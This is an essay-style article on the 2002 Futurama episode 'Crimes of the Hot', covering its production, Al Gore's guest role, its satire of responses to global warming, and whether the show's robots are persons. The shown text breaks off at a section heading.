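# Futurama's "Crimes of the Hot" and the plan to destroy all robots

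## The episode, its makers and its plot

"Crimes of the Hot" is a 2002 episode of *Futurama*, an American animated comedy set in the 31st century. The Earth is overheating, a scientist traces the heat to robot exhaust, and the President of Earth tries to destroy every robot at once. Al Gore, who lost the 2000 presidential election to George W. Bush, voices his own head, which is kept alive in a jar.

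Matt Groening, the creator of *The Simpsons*, devised *Futurama* and developed it with David X. Cohen, a *Simpsons* writer. Fox began showing it in March 1999. Its hero, Philip J. Fry, is a pizza delivery boy who falls into a freezing chamber on the last night of 1999 and wakes a thousand years later. He finds work at Planet Express, a delivery company whose ship has a one-eyed captain, Leela. The owner is Fry's distant nephew, Professor Hubert Farnsworth, a brilliant but very forgetful inventor more than 160 years old. Another scientist, Ogden Wernstrom, is Farnsworth's rival. Fry's best friend and roommate is Bender, a robot originally employed to bend girders. Bender smokes cigars, steals and drinks heavily, though alcohol also powers his fuel cells. Robots are common in this future and have jobs, friends and a religion of their own. Many come from the factories of Mom, a ruthless industrialist.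 The writers bring in historical figures as living heads kept in jars, and Richard Nixon's head has been president of Earth since a 1999 episode.

Aaron Ehasz wrote "Crimes of the Hot" and Peter Avanzino directed it. Fox first broadcast it on Sunday 10 November 2002 to about 4.15 million American viewers. The title plays on the film *Crimes of the Heart*, as The Avocado's *Futurama, Season Four, Episode Eight, "Crimes Of The Hot"* (2022) points out.

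That review places the episode in season four, while Microsoft's online store sells it as the first episode of season five. Both are correct, because the studio and Fox grouped the episodes differently. The studio made the original 72 episodes in four batches, and this one, with production code 4ACV08, was the eighth of the fourth batch. Fox then showed the episodes out of order over five television seasons. It opened the fifth with "Crimes of the Hot", a week before "Jurassic Bark", which comes just before it in production order, and two months before the episode meant to open the batch. The DVD sets follow production order, while some shops and broadcasters follow Fox's seasons.

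On the DVD commentary, Cohen recalled that his father had insisted on an episode about global warming, and joked that his father was then disappointed with the result. The series had already explained away global warming in "Xmas Story" (1999), in which Leela tells Fry that a nuclear winter cancelled it out. The show's writers put jokes ahead of continuity, and they brought global warming back for this episode.

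### The plot

The weather turns hot, and Farnsworth shows his staff an old educational film, "None Like It Hot!", to explain why. Politicians of an earlier age, the film explains, dealt with global warming by dropping a giant block of ice into the ocean. Greenhouse gases went on building up, so each drop needed more ice than the one before. Nixon's head now appears on the screen and hires Planet Express to fetch the next load from Halley's Comet, the only source big enough. The crew lands there and finds that earlier expeditions have mined the comet clean. (The animators first meant to draw it white and snowy. Cohen recalled that they then saw the difficulty: a comet with no ice left ought to be brown.)

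Without the ice, the Earth heats up quickly. A television report about African turtles that have migrated as far as Holland in search of cooler ground moves Bender to tears. He sees himself in them because they have tough shells and, he believes, rich inner lives, and because, like him, they cannot get up after falling on their backs. He flies to Holland and brings one home.

A civil defence van then drives past announcing a scientific conference on global warming in Kyoto. Gore's head hosts it and offers a bag of moon sapphires to anyone who can solve the problem. Wernstrom goes first, presenting a giant orbiting mirror that will turn away 40 per cent of the Sun's rays. A small meteor knocks the mirror out of position, and it sends a beam of concentrated heat across the Earth as the delegates flee.

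Farnsworth then confesses that decades earlier he designed the first really useful robot, sacrificing fuel economy for power. The Infosphere's *Sport-utility robot*, an entry in a fan-written encyclopedia of the series, dates the machine to 2927 and describes it as the first robot to pollute and the ancestor of most modern ones. Mom classed it as a light truck to get it past the emissions standards. Its descendants, including Bender, have been pouring out greenhouse gases ever since.

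Wernstrom concludes that every robot on Earth must be destroyed. He proposes this at a meeting of scientists, they agree, and Nixon, as President of Earth, carries out the plan. No parliament or gathering of world leaders votes on it. The man who designed the polluting robots is also in the hall, but nobody proposes any action against him. Bender is the only robot present to hear the proposal, according to The Infosphere's *Big Robot Party*.

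Nixon tricks the world's robots into gathering on the remote Galápagos Islands by sending them an animated card inviting them to a party. When they arrive, he asks them to stay for at least two hours. Wernstrom's mirror, still in orbit, now carries a cannon that can fire an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics. One shot at the islands would destroy all the robots.

Bender goes to the party knowing it is a trap. In Syfy's *Episode Recap*, Zoidberg, the company's lobster-like doctor, sees through the invitation, while according to The Infosphere, Bender knows about the trap because he attended the conference. In both accounts, he goes because the Earth will cool if the robots die, and his turtle will live.

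On the island, Bender whispers goodbye to the turtle. A robot with a built-in microphone is standing nearby, so the whole party hears that Nixon means to kill them. The robots panic, and Bender tries to persuade them that they ought to die for the planet and the turtles. Then the Planet Express ship lands with Fry, Leela and Farnsworth, who proposes that every robot point its exhaust at the sky and vent at the same moment. The thrust will push the Earth into an orbit further from the Sun, which will cool the planet and move it out of the path of Nixon's pulse. Cohen explained that the writers chose the Galápagos with this scene in mind, because they thought that anyone pushing the Earth out of its orbit would need to stand near the equator.

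The scheme needs all of the robots, but the stampede has knocked Bender and the turtle onto their backs, and the other robots' exhaust falls just short. While Bender laments his fate, the turtle rocks from side to side and rolls onto its feet. Bender, astonished and unwilling to be outdone by a turtle, does the same. His exhaust makes up the difference, the Earth moves, and the pulse passes into space.

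Nixon awards Farnsworth the Polluting Medal of Pollution. Earth's wider orbit has made the year a week longer, and The Infosphere's *Robot Party Week* records that Nixon names the extra week in honour of the robots he has just tried to destroy. The robots keep their engines. They have just added a good deal of greenhouse gas to the air, and nobody has removed any.

### Al Gore's part

Gore had already appeared in the *Futurama* episode "Anthology of Interest I", broadcast on 21 May 2000, when he was Vice President and running for president. He appeared as the leader of the "Vice Presidential Action Rangers", a squad that guards the space-time continuum and includes the physicist Stephen Hawking and the chess computer Deep Blue. He drew some criticism for appearing on *Futurama* while campaigning against violence and smoking and for family values. His spokesperson replied that viewers would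 take the appearance in the right spirit.

/Film's *How Futurama Got Al Gore To Guest Star* attributes Gore's involvement to his daughter Kristin, who joined the show during its third season as a staff writer and story editor. Her only credited script is "Leela's Homeworld", which starts with Bender dumping toxic waste in the sewers. Ehasz wrote "Crimes of the Hot", but IMDb's *Futurama (TV Series)* lists Kristin Gore among its staff writers. Her job on the show is a convincing explanation for Al Gore's return, but a weaker one for his first appearance, with the Action Rangers, which aired eight months before the third season began in January 2001. He seems to have been willing to appear before he had a relative on the staff.

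The part makes fun of Gore throughout. He is introduced at the conference as "the inventor of the environment and first emperor of the moon", and The Infosphere's *Al Gore's head* traces the first half of this introduction to the much-mocked claim that he had created the Internet. His credits include *Earth in the Balance*, the environmental book the real Gore published in 1992, and a far more popular successor, *Harry Potter and the Balance of Earth*. Gore could not attend the script read-through, so voice actor Maurice LaMarche read his lines, with Kristin Gore in the room. LaMarche later joked that it was one of the highlights of his career.

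Two days before the broadcast, and three days after midterm elections that left the Republicans in charge of Congress, Gore gave an interview to the Associated Press. The blog post *You can't make this stuff up!* (2002) preserves a fuller text of the agency's story than many newspapers printed. The story opens by giving Congress to the Republicans and "control of the future" to Gore. "I think I may have a future as a disembodied head," Gore told the agency, and he doubted that "any political calculation" would have led him to the role. In Kansas, the Lawrence Journal-World's *People* column ran a shorter version under the headline "No chads in 'Futurama'", a reference to the scraps of punched ballot card that Florida's officials had argued over during the 2000 recount.

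Political reporters were less ready to rule out that Gore's appearance was calculated. He had kept a low profile after his defeat, but in November 2002 he began appearing often in public to promote *Joined at the Heart*, a new book about the family. The Washington Post described his return as "carefully choreographed" and treated the cartoon as part of it, and a day later the Christian Science Monitor wrote of a "new" Al Gore. Time's *The Making Of A Comeback* reported that he had startled a Manhattan audience by coming out, "reluctantly", for tax-funded health care. Salon (2002) noted that polls made him the clear favourite for the 2004 Democratic nomination, though he insisted that he had not decided whether to run and only wanted to sell some books.

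Whenever Gore appeared looser, people took it for strategy. Salon quoted his former pollster Harrison Hickman, who thought Gore had to do something different to get attention and correctly expected people to hold it against him. The Providence Phoenix's *Al Gore is toast* collected reactions to the new Gore. One political writer found him as scripted as before, and the warmest praise came from PR Week, a public relations magazine, which named his "charm offensive" its "PR Play of the Week".

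The production schedule is some evidence against the idea that Gore took the role as part of a plan. An episode of *Futurama* took six to nine months to make, so work on this one probably began no later than the spring of 2002, and Fox decided to move it to the front of the season. Gore also had reasons to accept without a strategist's advice, since his daughter worked on the show and he had written a book about the episode's subject. The Post's reading seems fair, however, for the interview he gave to a news agency on the Friday before the broadcast.

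The casting also put two defeated presidential candidates in one cartoon, both as heads in jars. *Is Gore the New Nixon?* (2002), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, took this as its starting point. It argued that Nixon had won the White House twice without much charisma, and that Gore had "done it once" and might do it again. Seven minutes later, the first user to reply asked when Gore had been president.

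### First and later reviews

Kathie Huddleston reviewed the episode for Sci Fi Weekly on 4 November 2002, six days before the broadcast, and gave it a B. She found it "funny and irreverent", a solid effort but not one of the best, and thought it too "scattered". She liked the voices most, especially that of Gore, whom she called "a stitch".

The complaint that the episode is scattered is fair. Its 22 minutes include a comet, a conference, a runaway mirror, a robot's family tree and a turtle, and Bender's inability to get off his back exists only so that he can overcome it. Twenty years later, The Avocado's reviewer had the same reservation and called the emotional story "perfunctory", since Bender acquires and loses this flaw within the episode and never shows it again. The reviewer still ranked the episode as essential and admitted to having underrated it for years, partly because they shared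 its view of how people respond to climate change and so had overlooked how pointed the satire was.

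## How the episode satirises the response to global warming

The characters who make things worse in "Crimes of the Hot" all accept that the Earth is warming. The show had joked about denial in its first season, when the mayor of New New York listed global warming as a scientific fraud, as The Infosphere's *Global warming* points out. By 2002 the writers had turned to people who believe in the problem and have a remedy ready. In this episode, those characters drop ice in the sea, move a polluting machine into a more lenient legal category and put a mirror in space, none of which removes the greenhouse gases.

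### The ice cubes

In the filmstrip, "None Like It Hot!", the narrator tells a girl named Susie, whose ice cream has melted, that the culprit "isn't foreigners" but global warming. He introduces Mr. Sunbeam, a cheerful visitor from the Sun who has come to brighten her day. When Mr. Sunbeam turns to leave, a gang of greenhouse gases beats him up, and soon the Earth is full of dead sunbeams whose rotting corpses heat the air.

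When Susie asks how to get rid of the gases, the narrator instead describes the ice drops, a cheap, last-minute remedy that began in 2063. He credits them to "our handsomest politicians" and compares them to the ice that Daddy puts in his drink every morning. The gases keep building up and the cubes keep growing, yet he concludes that this solves the problem "once and for all". When Susie says "But", he interrupts her by shouting the phrase again. Gore showed the whole exchange to his audience in his 2006 documentary, *An Inconvenient Truth*.

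The cartoon's science is about half right. In the real greenhouse effect, sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground, which gives off that heat as invisible infrared radiation, according to Penn State's *5.3 Green House Effect*. Greenhouse gases absorb some of the infrared and emit it again. Part of it goes up, where gases higher in the atmosphere can absorb it again, and part comes back down and warms the surface further, according to Climate Institute's *How do Greenhouse Gases Actually Warm the Earth* (2026). If people add more of these gases, less heat escapes, and the Earth warms until it is again losing as much energy as it receives.

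The filmstrip wrongly shows greenhouse gases attacking sunlight. In Rutgers University's *The Inconvenience of Truth*, John L. Roeder, who took notes at a showing of Gore's film, called the animation the film's only "glaring error". He explained that carbon dioxide lets sunlight through in both directions but absorbs the infrared that the Earth emits after sunlight warms it, and returns about half of it. Sunlight that bounced off the ground, as Mr. Sunbeam does, would mostly escape. The sunbeams' corpses are also misleading, because heat does eventually leave the Earth.

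The cartoon conveys that energy comes in more easily than it goes out because of the gases. It is also right about the ice, and the satire depends on that. A block of ice absorbs a limited amount of heat as it melts, while the gases go on trapping heat every day. The narrator explains this well but refuses to conclude that ice can't solve the problem.

The Avocado's reviewer, writing in 2022, found the scheme funny because it is "internally consistent whilst obviously wrong", and took it as the key to the whole episode. The reviewer thought the episode satirises people who put a problem off with as little effort as possible, and compared them with people who carried on as normal through the Covid-19 pandemic. The reviewer also compared them with Americans in the Second World War who drove and partied as much as before when the government asked them to save petrol, an example from Daniel Yergin's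 history of the oil industry, *The Prize*.

Those comparisons fit only loosely. The drivers and the partygoers changed nothing, but the politicians in the filmstrip have a policy, which their successors continue for more than nine centuries. Theme Ontology's *Crimes of the Hot*, an entry in a catalogue of themes in fiction, files the ice under "climate change and bureaucratic inaction", but "inaction" is not quite right, because the government has worked hard enough to mine all the ice from Halley's Comet. It treats only the symptom, and because the effort is visible and works for a while, nobody has to deal with the cause. When the ice runs out, all the warming it was holding back arrives at once.

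### The light truck

Farnsworth's confession at the Kyoto conference moves the blame from politicians to a company. American viewers in 2002 would probably have recognised Mom's trick of classing the sport-utility robot as a light truck, because US law classed their own sport-utility vehicles (SUVs) the same way.

Since the 1978 model year the United States has set fuel-economy standards for new cars. Each manufacturer has to reach a certain average, in miles per gallon, across all the cars it sells in a year, and light trucks have a lower average of their own. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the programme, gave the figures for the 2002 model year in NHTSA's *Automotive Fuel Economy Program Annual Update Calendar Year 2001* (2002), two months before the broadcast:

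| Model year 2002 | Required fleet average |
|---|---|
| Passenger cars | 27.5 miles per gallon |
| Light trucks | 20.7 miles per gallon |

The fuel standards therefore allowed a fleet of light trucks to burn about a third more fuel per mile than a fleet of cars. The episode mentions emissions rather than fuel use, but the difference hardly matters for global warming because an engine emits more carbon dioxide as it burns more fuel.

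The lower standard made sense because vehicles that haul cargo or do other work need to be larger and heavier, as S&P Global explains. The government wrote the criteria for these vehicles in the late 1970s, and carmakers then built family vehicles that met the criteria. Four-wheel drive and high ground clearance could qualify a vehicle as a light truck even if its owner never drove off-road. In December 2002, the Congressional Research Service (2002) told legislators in passing that the light-truck class "also includes" SUVs.

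By then this exception was large. Light trucks made up 47 per cent of the cars and light trucks produced for the American market in the 2001 model year, nearly 2.8 times their share in 1980, according to NHTSA. Their average fuel economy also fell as makers added weight and power, from 21.7 miles per gallon in 1987 to 20.9 in 2001, when cars averaged 28.6.

For six years, Congress contributed to this by using the transport department's annual budget to forbid any increase in the light-truck standard. It lifted the ban only in December 2001. In August of that year, the House had voted 269 to 160 against a combined standard of 27.5 miles per gallon for cars and trucks by 2007. In March 2002, around the time the writers were probably working on the episode, the Senate voted to have NHTSA write new standards and then voted to freeze the one for pickup trucks.

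So Mom's manoeuvre is barely an exaggeration. She breaks no rule and changes only the robot's category, so it pollutes as much as before. The Avocado's reviewer read the scene as an attack on big business, which he or she said had made the crisis worse "in its hunt for the almighty dollar", and called the reclassification "obviously resonant with corrupt corporate actions". That seems right about Mom. But the real gap between the rules for cars and trucks was lawful and public, and legislators had repeatedly voted to keep it, so the scene satirises them too.

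The reviewer was more interested in Farnsworth, who went along with the design out of something like apathy and an infatuation with Mom. The reviewer singled out the line "I guess the environment can take one more for the team" as a poignant admission that people are knowingly giving up their health for luxury. This reading spreads the blame well beyond one company. The episode allows both views, but never settles how much of the blame belongs to the people who bought the robots.

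The episode also doesn't explain who was polluting before the robots. If the ice drops began in 2063 and Farnsworth's machine dates from 2927, greenhouse gases had been building up for more than 860 years before the first dirty robot. The Infosphere speculates that people had cleaned up their cars and factories by then, and that the robots started the problem again. The writers may simply have put the joke ahead of continuity, as they did with the nuclear winter. But the gap makes the conference look worse, because the scientists hear about one source of pollution and blame it for the whole problem, even though the robots did not design their own engines. The episode has already mocked the wish for such a culprit through the narrator's remark about foreigners.

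The real light-truck category remained in use long after the episode joked about it. NHTSA (2003) raised the light-truck standard five months after the broadcast, to 21.0 miles per gallon for 2005, 21.6 for 2006 and 22.2 for 2007, which left it well below the standard for cars. The agency did not propose to reclassify vehicles by their attributes and capabilities until December 2025, in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), with the change to start in model year 2028. S&P Global expected the proposal to move many utility vehicles back into the passenger-car category. The head of the agency signed the final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), on 25 September 2026. It amends the classification and resets the fuel-economy standards for model years 2022 to 2031.

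### The mirror

Wernstrom's mirror is a comic version of solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reducing the sunlight it absorbs, without removing greenhouse gases. The mirror is meant to shade the Earth, but a meteor tips it and it burns the Earth instead, killing people and destroying property.

The episode mocks Wernstrom's confidence here. He has staked the planet on one machine, and one of the most ordinary hazards of space defeats it. The Infosphere remarks that space is full of garbage and rocks. The news report about the turtles contains a smaller joke of the same kind. A newsreader hopes that Holland's windmills will keep the turtles cool, and her alien colleague Morbo bellows at her that windmills do not work that way.

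The accident is a weak argument against such schemes, though. A flat mirror could not focus sunlight into a heat ray, and an engineer could reply that a better mirror would have held its position. The more serious objection is that gases keep building up even while a mirror works, so if it ever fails, the warming it was masking comes quickly. The writers had already made that point better with the empty comet, where the only problem is that the ice runs out.

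The mirror's later use is sharper satire. With the planet overheating, the government fits the damaged mirror, its orbiting sunshade, with a weapon and points it at the robots. The Avocado's reviewer admired the plotting that brings the mirror back for the climax.

### The ending

Farnsworth's plan cools the Earth and saves the robots, so viewers can easily take the ending as a cure for global warming. The Infosphere describes the move to a wider orbit as a permanent fix. Syfy's recap ends with Farnsworth receiving a medal "for helping save the Earth" but does not name the medal.

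The new orbit has one clear advantage over ice, because ice melts and has to be replaced, while the planet stays in its new orbit without further effort. Otherwise the two remedies are much alike, since nobody redesigns the robots' exhaust. The robots will keep emitting greenhouse gases, the Earth will warm up again, and somebody will have to push it further out. The exhaust itself provides the push, so unlike the ice, this remedy consists of pollution, and each repeat would add to the problem that made it necessary.

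The medal suggests that the writers know the robots' emissions are still a problem. If they had wanted a plain victory, they had no reason to call it the Polluting Medal of Pollution, or to have Nixon pin it on the man who designed the engines. But the last scenes are warm, and a viewer could enjoy them without noticing that anything was left undone. Bender is back on his feet, the turtle is alive, there is to be a week of parties, and nobody at the ceremony asks what the robots will emit next year.

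An earlier episode makes it very unlikely that this was an oversight. In "A Big Piece of Garbage", which Fox showed in May 1999, a huge ball of rubbish is about to hit New New York. The people of Old New York had made it in the 20th century and put it on a barge, which sailed about for 50 years because no country would take it. (In 1987, port after port turned away a real barge of New York garbage, the *Mobro 4000*.) In 2052 the city used its mob connections to get a rocket and fired the ball into space. Scientists worried that it would come back, but the authorities ignored them, according to The Infosphere's *Giant ball of garbage*.

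The ball returns in the year 3000, and Farnsworth proposes to knock it away with a second ball of garbage. The citizens have forgotten how to make garbage, so Fry teaches them. Their ball drives the old one into the Sun and flies off into space, and Farnsworth receives a prize confiscated from Wernstrom.

Both stories end with more waste saving the world from waste and Farnsworth receiving an award. The 1999 plan is sounder because it at least gets rid of the original garbage ball, while in "Crimes of the Hot" the old greenhouse gases are all still in the air when Nixon hands out the medal. The earlier script also has a character point out the catch. In The Infosphere's *A Big Piece of Garbage*, Leela observes that the second ball may come back one day, and Fry replies, "Who cares? That won't be for hundreds of years." In "Crimes of the Hot", only Susie tries to raise the objection, near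 the beginning, and she is cut off after one word.

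## Whether the robots are machines or persons

Wernstrom proposes to stop the robots' exhaust by destroying every robot that emits it. If the robots are machines, his plan is a fairly sensible product recall, because a manufacturer has sold a dangerous design for decades and the government is taking it out of use. A person, in the moral sense, is a being whose own interests count and whom nobody may destroy merely because that would be useful to others. If the robots are persons, the plan would kill an entire population for a fault that their designer built into them.

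Theme Ontology leans towards treating the robots as persons. Its entry describes "an ethical dilemma centered around sacrificing sentient robots to save humans" and files it under "the calculus of human life".

Even if the robots are persons, that does not quite settle whether they may be destroyed, because their exhaust endangers everybody else. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "innocent threat" for someone who endangers another person through no fault of their own. In his example, somebody has thrown a man down a well, and he is about to crush the person at the bottom. Some philosophers think the person at the bottom may kill the falling man in self-defence, but only if there is no other way to survive. Wernstrom never checks whether people could survive without destroying the robots.

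### A recall or a mass killing

Nobody at the conference suggests repairing the robots. This is odd even for a recall, since a carmaker that recalls cars with bad brakes normally fixes the brakes. The omission looks worse after "Obsoletely Fabulous", which Fox showed eight months later. In The Infosphere's *Transcript:Obsoletely Fabulous*, Mom unveils Robot 1-X, which runs on pollution and gives off oxygen. Her factory also upgrades old robots on a conveyor belt. Nobody says that the upgrade cleans their exhaust, and the writers may not have thought of any of this in 2002. But a company that can build Robot 1-X could presumably have done something about the older robots.

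In The A.V. Club's *Futurama*, which covers this episode and "Jurassic Bark", the reviewer similarly doubted at first that such an ingenious civilisation would keep using a design more than fifty years old, but on reflection decided that this was "perfectly plausible".

The scientists decide in front of Bender to destroy all robots, and they don't ask him anything. This fits the view that robots are machines, since people don't consult machines before getting rid of them. After that, however, the government treats the robots like people.

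Nixon gathers the robots by inviting them to a party, though he could have recalled them as products by writing to their owners or going to Mom. Taylor (2009), in *Welcome to the world of tomorrow today*, a master's thesis on the series, describes an earlier episode, "Mother's Day", in which Mom starts a robot rebellion by activating a program that every robot contains. She could probably order them all to a scrapyard the same way. Nixon's invitation works only on guests who can read it, like the idea of a party and decide to go, and asking them to stay for two hours makes sense only if they might otherwise leave early. Falling for a trap is not in itself a sign of personhood, since a hunter can lure an animal with food, but an animal can't accept an invitation.

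(Nixon pays for the use of Wernstrom's mirror with the headless body of Spiro Agnew, his old vice-president. Robots are not the only ones whose bodies this government treats as goods.)

The panic on the island is also hard to explain if the robots are only machines. It starts before the pulse is fired, when nothing has hurt them. They have overheard Bender's farewell to a turtle and worked out that they are going to be destroyed, and they badly want to go on living.

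Farnsworth has no switch that will make all the robots vent at once, so he lands, explains the idea and asks them to do it. Their cooperation shows that they can understand a plan and carry it out together, though it doesn't prove they are generous, since they are saving their own lives as well as the planet. The scientists at Kyoto could have had that help from the start if they had treated the robots as people with a stake in the problem.

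All this evidence is about cartoon characters, and a cartoonist can give feelings to any object, so it can't show that a real machine could be a person. Within the story, though, the case that the robots are persons is very strong, and the humans who treat them as equipment rely on their being more than equipment.

A later episode, *Lethal Inspection*, treats Bender both as a product subject to quality control and as a person who has to run for his life. According to The Infosphere, he calls Mom's company for technical support and reports that he is defective, and she responds by firing a missile at him. Hermes, the office manager at Planet Express, explains that Mom can't risk having a defective product on the streets and will kill Bender to protect her reputation.

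### Bender and the turtle

Bender weeps over turtles in "Crimes of the Hot", although three years earlier, in "I Second That Emotion" (1999), he flushed Leela's pet, Nibbler, down the toilet out of jealousy. Taylor credits Bender with humour, anger, jealousy and desire, but finds that he seems to lack empathy, which she considers a deeper emotion than the others.

The Avocado's reviewer takes this as a reference to the empathy test in Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) and in *Blade Runner*, Ridley Scott's 1982 film of the book. In the novel, androids pass for human, and bounty hunters hunt and kill them. A hunter reads out short scenes, many of them about harm to animals, while an instrument measures tiny reactions in the suspect's face and eyes. Androids have no empathy, so they react later than humans or in the wrong way. The film's term for killing an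 android is "retire", a euphemism much as "recall" would be.

The film begins with such a test, and one of its questions closely fits Bender. The examiner describes a tortoise lying on its back, baking in the desert sun and unable to turn over without help, and asks the suspect why he isn't helping it. The suspect, an artificial human, grows agitated and soon shoots the examiner.

The Avocado's reviewer offers no evidence that the writers had the test in mind, but an overturned turtle would be a remarkable coincidence. The series had parodied the test before. In "Fear of a Bot Planet" (1999), Fry and Leela disguise themselves as robots, and two guards ask whether they would prefer a puppy, a flower from a sweetheart or a large, properly formatted data file. Leela correctly chooses the file, though a guard says the flower would also have been acceptable. Taylor identifies the scene as a joke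 about *Blade Runner*.

If the allusion is deliberate, Bender passes a test designed to detect artificial beings like him, because he sees the animal on its back and goes to help. But his empathy is rather self-centred, since he feels for turtles because he thinks they resemble him. Nobody can confirm his claim that he and the turtle both have rich inner lives, and a manufacturer could build a robot to cry. Taylor cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks that if people come to believe in robots' emotions, they will begin to empathise with them and gradually grant them rights, as they have with animals. She adds that people will care less if they think the emotions are only simulated. The humans around Bender see him upset fairly often but never raise this doubt about him.

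Bender's readiness to die is better evidence that he is a person than his tears are. A machine that wears out for somebody's benefit has not sacrificed itself, because sacrifice requires wanting to go on existing and wanting something else more. In a line quoted by The A.V. Club, Bender reminds Fry that there are "lots of things I'm willing to kill for". He then leaves, prepared to die for a turtle. In a review of a later episode, "The Inhuman Torch", The A.V. Club observed that Bender can plot to destroy the world one week and plan to die for it the next. Both schemes seem in character because both come from "big, over-sized ambition".

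Bender's consent doesn't make the plan less terrible for the other robots, because he can agree only for himself. He keeps the truth from the other guests until he accidentally reveals it over the microphone, and only then asks them to die as well. Theme Ontology describes this kindly, saying that he "encouraged other robots of the world to follow his example".

Nixon never asked for volunteers. He tricked Bender, who would have agreed, along with all the robots who would have refused, and Bender's willingness does not excuse the deception.

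### The objection to the turtle story

The A.V. Club's reviewer was much less impressed with the turtle. The reviewer found the episode "a hoot to watch" but thought it had trouble choosing a central character. Farnsworth caused the crisis, so he ought to be the hero, but he drops out of the story after his confession and comes back near the end with a plan that saves everyone. The reviewer felt that Farnsworth had not earned this, because the episode lacks scenes in which he faces up to what he did.

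That leaves Bender as the nearest thing to a lead. The reviewer objected that his inability to get up "doesn't make a darn bit of sense", because he has arms and the reviewer could not remember it coming up before. Bender is adorable with the turtle, but the reviewer saw "no real resonance" between their friendship and the robots' responsibility for global warming. Bender should have made the danger to the planet feel personal, but "the expected connection never actually arrives". When the turtle rolls over, Bender learns a lesson about physics. The reviewer found the effort to give him something to overcome "forced".

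The scenes do, however, make the threat to the planet personal for Bender, and fairly directly, through the turtle. His exhaust has helped to drive the turtles out of Africa, though he doesn't know this when he brings one home. He works it out after Farnsworth's confession and says so in a line that The Avocado's reviewer found endearing: "We're destroying the world and killing the turtles!" The turtle is also why he goes to the party. Without it he would have no reason to accept his own destruction, and he could have warned the others.

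Both stories also involve a problem caused by how a body is built. The turtle can't get up because of its shape, and the robots can't help polluting because of how Farnsworth designed them. But viewers have to notice this parallel themselves, and the ending doesn't develop it. Bender overcomes his weakness but never tries to pollute less.

The reviewer was wrong that the episode never makes the connection, but right that the writers did little with it. The complaints about Farnsworth and Bender's arms still hold. The Avocado's reviewer called the explanation for Bender's weakness "deliberately flimsy" and hilarious, which is a good defence of the joke but not of the plot.

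### Robots in other episodes

"Fear of a Bot Planet" had already told a similar story with the roles reversed. The crew has to deliver a parcel, which turns out to contain lug nuts, to Chapek 9, a planet colonised by robots who hate humans. Its ruling elders want all humans dead, and as Taylor recounts, they find humans "useful as a scapegoat" because the public might otherwise notice the shortage of lug nuts.

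The comparison with Kyoto is imperfect because humans have nothing to do with the shortage on Chapek 9, whereas the robots on Earth really are heating the planet. In both cases, however, the blame protects those with more power. The elders keep their positions, and Farnsworth and Mom go unpunished.

In the same episode, Bender's best friend, Fry, gives the bluntest statement of the view that robots are machines. When Bender tells him that robots inhabit Chapek 9, Fry replies, "Kind of like how a warehouse is inhabited by boxes." Taylor suggests that Fry doesn't count robots as alive because his idea of life is rooted in biology. Fry hasn't entirely changed his mind by a much later episode, in which he rescues a man instead of a robot. According to Pop Thruster's *Futurama, "Ghost in the Machines"* (2024), Bender is deeply upset to discover that his friend values human lives more highly.

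"Obsoletely Fabulous" is about obsolete robots. It opens at a trade show where visitors walk through a soul detector. It beeps for Fry, who has to pay ten dollars, but not for Bender. Farnsworth buys a Robot 1-X, which does Bender's jobs better than he does, and Leela tells Bender that it is "just a tool". Farnsworth then decides that Bender needs an upgrade to make him compatible with the new robot.

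At the factory Bender watches another robot, Roberto, go into the machine wanting to stab the new models and come out calling them his friends. Bender protests that the technician has taken away Roberto's "robo-humanity". He then seems to escape to a desert island, but he is dreaming during his own upgrade, and he wakes up loving the new robots too.

Nobody at Kyoto proposed repairing the robots instead of destroying them, but the question of personhood complicates that option too. A mechanic can replace a car's exhaust without altering a mind, because a car doesn't have one. If robots are persons, a repair that also altered their minds could seriously wrong them, so even a humane alternative to Wernstrom's plan would have needed their consent.

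In "Free Will Hunting" (2012), Bender goes on trial for mugging some girl scouts. His lawyer argues that a robot is an automaton without free will and so can't be guilty of anything, as io9's *Futurama finally shows us Bender's one actual ideal* describes. Bender is horrified and sets off to find a way to make his own decisions.

The lawyer's argument would have been a poor defence at Kyoto. It clears the robots of blame for the warming only by classing them as things that people may scrap. Wernstrom also had no need to prove them guilty, since his plan required only that they emitted the gas.

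### Writing on robot rights

As of late 2026, it is hard to find anyone who uses "Crimes of the Hot" to argue about what people owe to robots. Reviewers treat the episode mainly as a climate story, and people who write about Futurama's robots usually choose other episodes.

Taylor complained in 2009 that Futurama had received little scholarly attention. She writes about posthumanism, which she describes as the view that technology is already part of what makes people who they are. She develops her account of Bender through episodes such as "Fear of a Bot Planet" and "I Second That Emotion".

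Bishop's undergraduate essay *From Alcoholic Robots to Robosexuality* argued that the robots stand in for present-day humans. His main example is "Proposition Infinity" (2010), in which Bender and a human colleague campaign to legalise marriage between robots and humans. Bishop reads this as support for same-sex marriage, and the parallel is clear. If the robots in "Crimes of the Hot" also stand in for humans, Nixon's plan is a massacre. But that reading assumes the robots are persons, so it can't help decide whether a machine could be one.

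Courtland Lewis and Shaun P. Young's collection *Futurama and Philosophy* (2012) comes closer to that problem. According to the publisher's description, the book explains why Bender is "a responsible moral being". Bishop quotes one contributor, Ryan Jenkins, who notes that the robots "appear to make decisions" and to remember the past, just as humans do. The word "appear" leaves open whether any mind lies behind the behaviour.

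The philosopher David Gunkel's book *Robot Rights* (2018) separates the question of whether robots can have rights from the question of whether they should. Someone might hold that robots can't have rights but that people should grant them anyway. In an interview on Podchaser, Gunkel also distinguished moral agents, who can deserve praise or blame for their actions, from moral patients, whom others can treat well or badly. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent.

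The trial in "Free Will Hunting" is about whether Bender is a moral agent, someone who can be guilty of a crime. Whether the plan in "Crimes of the Hot" is wrong depends on whether he is a moral patient, someone whose interests count. He could have a claim not to be destroyed even if he isn't an agent. The turtle can't be guilty of anything either, and Bender still thinks its life is worth protecting.

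In his later book, *Person, Thing, Robot*, Gunkel challenges the choice between the two readings. He argues that robots fit neither category, person or thing, and that it is a mistake to force them into either. Bender, for example, has a job and a best friend, yet his employer can send him back to the factory for an upgrade. A new category might well suit him better, but it would still need a rule about whether a president may destroy everyone in it.

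## How climate campaigners and physicists used the episode

In 2006, Al Gore showed the filmstrip in *An Inconvenient Truth*, Davis Guggenheim's documentary about Gore's long-running slide show on global warming. Physicists were more interested in the ending, because the writers gave an exact figure for how much longer the year became.

### The clip and the campaigners

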